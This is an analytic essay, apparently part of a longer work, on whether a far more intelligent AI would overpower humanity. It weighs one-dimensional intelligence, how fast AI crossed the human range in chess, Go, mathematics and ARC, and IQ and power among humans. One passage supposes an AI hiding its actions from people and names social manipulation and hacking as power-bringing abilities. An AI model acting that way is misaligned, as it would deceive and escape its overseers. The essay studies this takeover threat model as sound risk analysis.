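Chollet argues that we can only measure intelligence relative to tasks we care about, and he rejects the idea of ranking all minds on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well on one fitness test tend to do well on others, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but even the fittest athlete is not adapted to the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way.

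Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar point against Bostrom in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a "one-dimensional value". Davis says that processing speed, brain size and memory do have such values, but that we don't know how they relate to intelligence and have no useful measure of intelligence across animals. He accepts Bostrom's point that Einstein and the village idiot are close in intelligence compared with a man and a mouse. But he asks what would follow if a supercomputer compared with us as an elephant does with a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control them.

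MIRI's 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, says that Bostrom's argument does not depend on treating intelligence as a single dimension. It quotes his remark that one could represent a mind's abilities as a profile in many dimensions. Bostrom also doubted that one big number would be informative. He wrote that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be good at IQ questions and little else.

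MIRI adds a story about a Sumerian merchant who, soon after the invention of writing, sees that it lets people store and share good ideas. He predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. Strictly speaking, no such quantity exists, but the merchant would predict the future better than his neighbours who expected nothing to change.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to their book. They also accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees".

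This is a good reply to the objection that the gorilla argument fails if intelligence has more than one dimension. It is a weaker reply to Davis, whose main complaint was that Bostrom's expectation of rapid progress beyond the human level relies on treating intelligence as one-dimensional. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave unclear how one mind can be plainly ahead of another if there is no single scale to compare them on.

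### Ranking minds without a single number

One way to make their reply exact is to compare minds one ability at a time. Mind A outranks mind B if A is at least as good as B on every relevant ability and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it can leave some pairs unranked. The scores below are invented, and only the order within each column matters.

| | Planning | Persuasion | Visual memory |
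|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Human | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Machine 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Any scoring system that gives some weight to each ability would rank machine 1 above the human and the human above the chimpanzee, however it weighs persuasion against planning. Likewise, system X did better than system Y in both environments, so it beat Y on every reference machine regardless of the weights.

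Machine 2 has the same scores as machine 1 except in persuasion, where it scores lower than machine 1 and slightly lower than the human. Neither machine 2 nor the human now outranks the other. We could still rank them by adding up their scores. If all three abilities count equally, machine 2 wins by 21 to 17. If persuasion counts ten times as much as each of the others, the human wins by 71 to 66. Which of them is "more intelligent" depends on the weights, and the table gives no basis for choosing them.

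Under this rule, a mind that scores slightly lower on even one trivial ability cannot rank above another, however large its lead elsewhere. If we count enough abilities, hardly any mind will outrank any other. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a less intelligent player can do better. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. On the thirteenth note, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

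The comparison depends on which abilities count as "relevant", and we have to choose them before we look at who won. Otherwise we could pick the ones at which humans beat gorillas. MIRI suggests using "intelligence" for the kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or on a particular environment, and this suggestion has the same problem as Russell's definitions.

The ordering also ranks minds without measuring how far apart they are. Machine 1 might be vastly better than people at planning and only a little better at persuasion, in which case there is no single distance between them. Premise 3 would then have to be that a superintelligence exceeds us by a large enough margin in each of the abilities that bring power. This claim is clearer than the original but harder to establish.

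### Chimpanzees and short-term memory

If we raise the chimpanzee's visual memory score in the table from 4 to 6, the human no longer outranks the chimpanzee. An experiment at Kyoto University seemed to support the higher score. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed chimpanzees and university students numerals on a touchscreen, then covered each numeral with a white square. The chimpanzees and students had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals.

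In a test of memory for numerals on a screen, students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu both got about 80% of trials right when the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. The researchers then cut the time to 210 milliseconds, which is shorter than an average human eye movement (Roberts and Quillinan, *The Chimp Challenge*). The students fell to about 40%, but Ayumu stayed at nearly 80%. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa concludes that young chimpanzees are "superior to human adults in the immediate memory of details".

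The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. When Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson gave two students enough practice, both did substantially better than Ayumu. Collins reviews the criticism in his blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and concludes that the claim of superior working memory does not hold up. He also cites a 2022 review in which Read, Manrique and Walker put chimpanzee working memory at two items, give or take one, and question whether the numeral task tests working memory.

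Chimpanzees may still be quicker at part of the task. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 700 milliseconds to respond with both one-digit and two-digit numerals. People took about 1,000 milliseconds with one-digit numerals and 1,500 with two-digit ones. But the people were again new to the task, and the other two chimpanzees slowed down on two-digit numerals much as people did.

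Humans are therefore probably better than chimpanzees at this too, at least when both have practised. But it would matter little if they weren't, because a chimpanzee that could remember nine numerals after seeing them for a fifth of a second still couldn't stop people from cutting down its forest. Humans also lack some abilities that other animals have. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, notes that people can't learn to speak animal "languages" and that human abilities only partly overlap with those of dolphins, elephants or mice. If the gorilla argument required humans to be better at everything, its first premise would be false.

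### Uneven abilities in AI

Current AI systems are harder to compare on a single scale, since the same model can do advanced mathematics and then miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such failures. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each made up of one original question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved the original.

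The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. The same five models did this for 86% of the groups on average. Much of this drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers instead of one, since a system that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen right only 85% of the time.

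The human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered each question only once, so we don't know how often a person would get the same question right sixteen times in a row. These results therefore don't show that people are more reliable than the models.

The test gives good evidence that different things are hard for people and for models. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy were correlated at −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. On the strict standard, Google's Gemini 4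 Carbon improved from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions when it used more reasoning, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

This looks more like machine 2 than machine 1, but these figures do not prove that the best model is worse than people at any of the tasks. The correlation used the average of all 18 models, including some small, cheap ones, and people and models answered partly different sets of questions.

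### Whether the gaps would matter

Yampolskiy argues that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is superior to humans "in a few strategic domains". Bostrom lists strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity as the abilities he thinks matter in this way. If this list is right, a system could be worse than a child at something not on it, such as counting mugs in a cluttered photograph, and still surpass every human in the abilities that bring power.

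A capable system can also work around its weaknesses. Chollet points out that people are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, but this has not held humanity back much because people built calculators. A machine that was bad at counting objects could use a separate vision program, take another photograph or pay someone to look. Trying again would often help as well. In nearly every group of four questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, each leading model got at least one answer right, and a model that made any mistakes in a group usually missed only one question. It could therefore often catch its errors by checking its answer against a similar case.

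Some gaps would be more serious. A system that could not persuade anyone might be unable to use its other abilities if all its plans required human help. Opponents can also find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as the players who beat OpenAI Five did. Small error rates also add up over a long plan. If each of a hundred steps works 99% of the time and the system cannot repeat a failed step, the plan succeeds only about 37% of the time. In most research or engineering, the system could notice the mistake and try again. But it might not get a second chance if the failed step was meant to hide its actions from people.

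## How wide the range of human ability is

Even where a single scale makes sense, as it does in chess, people disagree about how much of the scale humans take up. If the least and most able people are close together, a steadily improving AI could go from the bottom of the human range to the top in weeks and would overtake everyone with little warning. If they are far apart, AI will spend years at roughly human level, and people will have time to study and regulate it before they face anything superhuman.

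### Yudkowsky's diagram

Yudkowsky thought the village idiot and Einstein were close together in intelligence. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, describes two lines he often drew in lectures. The first is the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot on the left to Einstein on the right. The second has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the two humans side by side, and continues a long way to the right. He placed the two humans together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought Einstein had at most a few "engine tweaks", too small a difference for a chimpanzee to notice.

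Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved the right-hand end for a brain the size of Jupiter. He admits that this idea came from science fiction, which isn't evidence. The essay also gives a better argument that intelligence could exceed Einstein's. Evolution adapted our brains to hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and we struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, so our brains are unlikely to be close to the best possible ones for physics.

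The diagram has no units, and "distance" on it could mean at least three things:

- **Brain design:** how different two brains are in structure.
- **Performance:** how much better one mind does at a particular task.
- **Time:** how long AI developers need to get from one level to the other.

Yudkowsky's essay is about brain design, and he seems right about that. Hofstadter was probably thinking of performance. A typical adult is no better than a chimpanzee at inventing general relativity, so Einstein does belong far to the right of both on a scale of performance at that task.

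Readers worried about the diagram mostly because of what it seemed to imply about time. Scott Alexander spells this out in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. This follows only if engineers can move quickly between similar designs, but they can spend decades looking for a small improvement.

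### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research project for which Katja Grace writes, has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range at several tasks.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) | better than any human (2006) | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner (1987 or earlier) | better than any human (2017) | over 30 years |
| English draughts | beginner | better than any human | over 30 years |
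| StarCraft, a video game | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | untrained person (2012) | trained person (2015) | 3 years |

The chess estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The estimate starts in 1957, when a machine played at an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, according to a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source for this figure. The estimate ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above the highest rating any human has achieved. AI Impacts did not use the more famous date of 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

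These figures also suggest that progress was not unusually fast or slow at the human level. The best programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best engine on the Swedish list reached 3558. Chess programs took half a century to cross the human range because it was 2,100 points wide.

The data for Go are worse, because most early programs didn't play in human tournaments and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about them. Grace estimates that AI took over 30 years to cross the human range. This is consistent with MIRI's account, in which AI overtook the professionals in a single year, because nearly all of the 30 years was spent getting past amateurs. Someone who started paying attention only when programs could challenge professionals would have had very little warning.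 The three days reported for AlphaGo Zero cover only the training of a finished method and leave out the decades people spent finding it.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system gets one right if any of its five guesses is correct. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A neural network passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The benchmark for a trained person was 94.9%, the score of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, and another network did slightly better in 2015. Few people try to get good at this task, so AI might have taken longer than three years to go from passing the untrained median to beating a real champion.

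The games therefore suggest that AI will spend decades near human level, while the photographs suggest a few years. Grace had noticed the slow pattern earlier, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). She wrote that the tasks she knew of where machines had crossed the human range quickly were mostly easy or narrow ones, such as arithmetic. She expected general AI to take some time as well to get from the least demanding jobs to AI research, because combining many gradually improving skills would not produce a sudden jump.

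She also suggested that general AI might cross the human range much sooner if it came to work more like a brain, because extra hardware might then improve it more. Doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, but she roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. She admits that this estimate combines several shaky correlations, including one of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence.

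### Why human scores spread so widely

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read Grace's histories, and he looked for ways to reconcile the two.

Grace suggested that human ability varies widely because each generation introduces new harmful mutations, some of which make brains work less well. Breaking a random part can make a car much slower, but this doesn't show that a faster car would be easy to build. Similarly, people might vary a lot in ability even if the human brain were very hard to improve on. Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

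Alexander suggested that our brains may be built for other things and play chess only by a clumsy workaround. He imagined a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. A bad chess player might be using his brain this way, while a master has found how to use more of it directly. If so, the early chess programs were competing with a tiny part of the brain's power. But Alexander noted that driving uses abilities built into our brains, and self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers when he wrote.

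Alexander also considered that AI might never really be "at human level". A self-driving car could have much faster reflexes than any person but be much worse at driving on ice, so that its average ability would fall within the range of human drivers. This fits the uneven abilities of current models. He still found it surprising that the average should land in the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both sides have a chance, which is why nobody competes with a spreadsheet at adding columns.

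He thought the best explanation for the data was that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach 20 and kept up the same pace would need another 45 to reach Einstein. He found weak support in brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The range among the men was almost as large as the gap between the smallest human brain in the sample and the largest chimpanzee brain. But he also worried that if evolution raised intelligence so far in so short a time, it may be easy to keep raising it once the basic design works, just as people who can build a hydrogen bomb can build a bigger one by adding hydrogen.

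Differences in training are a simpler explanation for much of the spread. In an online debate about the diagram, one person objected that most adults do badly at chess, programming or physics because they have hardly practised. A thousand years ago the typical person couldn't read or do arithmetic, and schools changed that without changing anyone's genes. The ImageNet range necessarily reflects training, because it compares people who had studied the categories with people who hadn't.

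To see how much intelligence contributes, we would have to compare how quickly people learn the same thing, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. The objector cited a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children were therefore about as far from the best humans as from the monkeys. But this is one old experiment, and a five-year-old is a poor substitute for an adult of low ability.

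Small differences in several abilities can also multiply into a large difference in results. The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed the best-known IQ tests, concluded in the 1930s that on abilities measured in natural units, the best person in a thousand usually does only two or three times as well as the worst. If success at research depends on five such abilities multiplied together, and each varies by a factor of 2.5, the best researcher will produce almost a hundred times as much as the worst.

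The training objection weakens the chess and Go histories as evidence about brains, but AI developers had to cross the range from beginner to champion whatever its cause. If practice separates most beginners from most experts, though, an AI that is good at learning in general could cross that range much more quickly, perhaps in a single training run, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### How far above us chess goes

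In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding uses chess to argue that the diagram gets the distances backwards. He puts an early beginner's rating at about 300 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, at 2882. He also cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3600. On these figures, Carlsen is about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play. A later section covers Vinding's main objection, that the step from apes to humans can only happen once.

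Under the Elo formula, a player who is 700 points behind can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(700/400)) = 1/(1 + 56.2) ≈ 1.7%

of the available points. (Vinding says around 1.5%.) A draw is worth half a point, so in a hundred games against the perfect machine Carlsen might get three or four draws and lose the rest. A beginner who is 2,582 points behind Carlsen could expect one point in nearly three million games.

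Vinding is right that the second gap is much bigger in Elo points, but Carlsen would still almost certainly lose a game to the machine. In a real conflict, it would matter little that a beginner's chances were even worse. A player rated 2182, whom Vinding would class as an expert, is also 700 points behind Carlsen and has the same slim chance against him as he has against the machine. So the gap above the best human can be small compared with the human range and still decide nearly every game.

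Chess engines have since passed the 3600 ceiling. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer random chess, a variant where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Even the tenth-best engine in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) is above 3600.

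These ratings are not directly comparable with Carlsen's, because they come from games between engines. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so testers could add 500 points to every engine on a list without changing any prediction. The lists therefore don't prove that Stockfish has passed 3600 on the human scale, but they do give us reason not to treat 3600 as the point where improvement stops. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit in 2020.

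Vinding's comparison holds even if we accept Stockfish's rating of 3792. Stockfish would be 910 rating points above Carlsen, who could expect to score about 0.5% against it, but the human range would still be nearly three times as wide as that gap. Perfect play would need a rating of about 5,460 to reverse the comparison.

One reason to expect a limit in chess, though, is that most experts believe a game without mistakes ends in a draw. If so, a player who almost never makes a mistake can draw most games even against a perfect opponent, so more insight would not improve the opponent's score much. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game, and science and strategy may leave far more room for improvement.

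### What Yudkowsky took back

Language models do a bit of almost everything, so they provided a test of the diagram that game programs could not. In 2025 someone on social media wrote that recent years had shown the diagram, with its tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", and blamed this partly on youthful idealism. He later confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

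He defended himself by pointing out that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years. That is short compared with the half-century that chess took, and shorter than Hofstadter's picture might suggest. But the percentage is a strange measure, because the time people have to prepare doesn't depend on how many decades AI had already spent far below human level. In five years, companies can release several generations of models and governments can pass laws. Five years is also much longer than the weeks or months that some people who had worked with Yudkowsky or read his early writing remembered him expecting the jump to take.

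Others in the discussion pointed out that the essay's main claim was about how much room there is above humans, and that AI's slow progress through the human range had no bearing on it. Yudkowsky said he had not been talking about the room above humans when he admitted his mistake. The others seem right, because slow progress through the human range does not show that the limit of ability is just above it.

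The participants also disagreed about why the crossing had been slower than he expected. One suggestion was that language models reached roughly human level quickly by imitating the huge amount of text people have written, then slowed down because there is far less text by Einsteins to imitate. If so, an AI that learned in another way might still cross the range very fast. Another participant replied that he saw no slowdown, and that performance had improved fairly steadily as developers used more computing power.

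Benchmark data also suggest that AI will take about five years to go from average to top human performance. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combines results on technical and scientific tests and estimates that AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and specialists in 2025. It forecasts that AI will reach the top human performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The human data behind these dates are sparse, so the actual date could easily fall outside that interval.

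### Recent crossings

AI has recently improved much faster on some hard tasks. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a researcher in the right field several days. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which would be three of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The new model also solved the one problem that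 no earlier AI had solved.

Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, so more than a third of the originals had been faulty. A perfect mathematician might not have scored much above 60% on the old version. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. This doesn't seem to have helped its models much, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen.

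AI therefore took roughly fourteen months to go from solving a few of these problems to solving nearly all of them. Crossing the whole human range in mathematics took longer. Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so the models were already far above the average person in July 2025. As in Go, AI seems to have passed through the specialists' part of the range much faster than the amateurs' part.

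The 97.6% figure also doesn't show where the best mathematicians are. No single person has sat the test, and because the problems come from many fields, even an excellent mathematician would probably fail most of them. Problems that nobody had solved give a better idea of ability beyond that level. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 important open questions posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and five in total when Epoch gave it more attempts and more money. The model therefore solved problems that human mathematicians had not, although it failed on most of the list.

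In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems with known solutions of up to twelve pages. Thirty experts graded the answers. The best system got nine right, two more than in the previous round. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven.

ARC-AGI-3 has an actual human baseline. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, which players have to work out by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. OpenAI gives the model's score as 99.9%, against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score depends heavily on the software around the model. With ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. The model passed the median, but we don't know how much better the most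 skilled players would do. Because the test measures how efficiently a system learns something new, the jump is harder to attribute to long practice at one task than the chess results were.

These crossings happened at different times for different skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which predates the ARC-AGI-3 result, estimated that AI was only just reaching the level of skilled generalists at carrying out tasks on its own, and was still behind human experts at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. AI as a whole could therefore stay near human level for many years, even if it spent only a year or two there at each skill. People would have those years to get used to AI in general, but much less time to react when it overtook them at a dangerous skill.

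## What greater intelligence earns one human over another

According to the gorilla argument, a mind that is far ahead in intelligence will be far ahead in power too. People also differ in intelligence, so we can look for the same link within our own species. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this link is weak. She writes that the big differences in power between people are "not seemingly about intelligence". People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, apparently earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than average. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, is not a major force in the world. Grace adds that comedians and songwriters, who get ahead by showing off their intelligence, are more likely to become rich and famous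 than engineers, who use theirs to make decisions.

Some of this evidence is weak. Mensa is mainly a social club and has never tried to run anything. An engineer's salary is also a poor measure of their achievements, because most of the benefit of a better turbine goes to people who use electricity. But Grace's claims about income and office can be checked against much larger studies.

### Pay and high office

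The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the military tested nearly every man at about the age of 18. It tested their reasoning and measured their height, and psychologists interviewed them to score their "noncognitive ability", which covers things like persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers, and about 26,000 of them had run companies. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) ranked among Swedish men.

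| | Share of men who ranked lower |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

A cognitive score above 83% of men corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5%, so a commenter on Grace's post was clearly wrong, at least for this group, to guess that most very high earners have IQs above 130. The executives scored slightly lower than doctors, lawyers and engineers. An extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances of becoming a chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points. Large-company executives earned around twelve times as much as the general population, and still nearly ten times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for all three traits.

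*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study politicians. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (roughly 10 IQ points) above the average man, and members of parliament scored about 0.84 (roughly 13 points) above him. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and equals 15 points on the IQ scale.) Elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so most of their advantage did not come from growing up in a privileged family.

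Grace describes the scores of elected representatives as a slightly shifted curve. That is fair for the averages, but a small shift in the average makes a big difference at the extremes. If members of parliament varied in ability as much as other men did, a man with an IQ of 130 was about five times as likely to enter parliament as a man with an IQ of 100. His chances were still tiny, because the Swedish parliament has only 349 seats.

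Researchers disagree about what happens among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages around age 40. Ability and wages were strongly related overall. But above €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck and social background probably play a large part at this level.

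*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis with similar data on Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. Average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale, and 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest of nine bands of test scores. Terviö could not explain why the countries differ, but they may classify entrepreneurs' income differently. His note is a preliminary draft, and his data replaced the very highest wages with a single figure, so they can't show whether ability falls off among the very highest earners. The average man in Finland's top 1% was only at about the 80th percentile of ability. In both countries, top earners are well above average in ability, but most are not exceptional.

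This can happen even if exceptional ability helps a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people have exceptional ability and 100,000 are merely good, and that one in 100 of the exceptional people reaches the top, compared with one in 1,000 of the good. The exceptional people are ten times as likely to succeed, but only ten of them reach the top, alongside a hundred who are merely good. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which this effect is even stronger, because each success makes the next one more likely. Moderately able people who are lucky early can therefore pull far ahead, while the most able gain less from luck because they were already succeeding most of the time.

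### Patents, papers and doctorates

Intelligence seems to matter more for intellectual achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed over 5,000 talented people. It found most of them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for much older students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that an ordinary test for their age would have been too easy to separate the best from the very best.

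*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) reports on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By middle age, they had secured 681 patents and published 7,572 refereed articles. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are far above those of the general population, though most of the group held neither position.

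Differences within the top 1% mattered as well. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that the top quarter of this group was much more likely than the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, obtain patents, publish research and have high incomes. Similar differences appeared among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, published by RIOT IQ, which sells IQ tests, puts the advantage at about 3.6 times for doctorates, 3 times for patents and 2.3 times for an income in the top 5%. So there is no sign that extra ability stops being useful above some level. But a patent or a doctorate gives its owner very little control over other people.

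### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers often summarise results like these with a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, or "explains". If IQ and income had a correlation of 0.3, IQ would explain 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the variation in income. In the Swedish data, all three traits together explained about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay, whereas company size explained 39%.

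Differences in IQ can matter even if they account for only nine per cent of the variation in income. With a correlation of 0.3, a person whose IQ is two standard deviations above average can expect an income 0.6 standard deviations above average. If IQ and income both follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 130 will out-earn someone with an IQ of 100 about two times in three, and will be almost five times as likely to reach the top 1% of earners (3.5% against 0.7%). Grace is therefore right that you can't tell much about someone's power from their IQ, but a high IQ can still improve their chances considerably.

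The share of income variation that IQ explains also depends on how much the people in the sample differ in IQ. Suppose that in every group, each extra IQ point adds the same amount to income, and everything else, including luck, causes the same amount of scatter. If IQ explains 9% of the variation in the whole population, it will explain only about 2% in a group whose IQs vary half as much, perhaps people in the same profession. In an imaginary population whose IQs varied ten times as much, it would explain 91%. Statisticians call the weakening of a correlation in a narrow group "range restriction".

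A weak link between intelligence and power among humans is little evidence about how much power a superintelligence could gain, because its intelligence would be far outside the human range. Similarly, in a pool between 1 metre and 1.2 metres deep, depth explains almost nothing about which adults get into difficulty, but five metres of water would still be dangerous for those who can't swim.

The human evidence doesn't show that such a mind would be powerful either. An effect that is strong over one range can disappear over the next, as someone who can't swim is in about as much trouble in five metres of water as in fifty. We can learn little by extending the human figures to Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455, because two rules that give similar answers for people with IQs between 100 and 130 give very different answers for the AI. If each 30 points added $6,000 to $18,500 a year,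 as in Grace's estimate, the AI would earn about $1.3 million to $3.9 million more than an average person, which is ordinary pay for the head of a big company. If each 30 points instead raised earnings by 20% from a base of $50,000, it would earn more than ten million times the output of the world economy.

Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for these comparisons to be very informative. She replies that the gap between mediocre and top human performance is often large compared with the range below mediocre. In chess, she estimates that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players, and that between 400 and 2,800 separate amateur play from random moves. If the high estimate is right, the gap between amateur and random play is the larger one. But much of the range in chess comes from practice, and when two players differ that much in skill, the better one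 nearly always wins. Her example is therefore better evidence that worldly success is unlike chess than that intelligence doesn't matter.

### Why able people may not gain much power

One reason is that able people compete with each other. More than 60,000 of the Swedish men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. For each large-company chief executive, more than 100 men in lower management had traits at least as good as the median chief executive's. When so many qualified people want so few jobs, something other than ability, such as experience, contacts or luck, has to decide who gets them. A superintelligence would not face this competition from humans, but it might from other AI systems.

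People also share the same technology. Grace points out that geniuses today live much like everyone else because they buy the same phones and medicines, which an average person can use without understanding them. A brilliant chemist who invents a new drug usually has to sell it to benefit from it, and then her rivals can use it too. This limits the differences between people even if intelligence produced all the technology, a possibility examined in the later section on accumulated culture. An AI that kept its inventions to itself would not share its advantage, but it would also give up the money and help that people get by trading.

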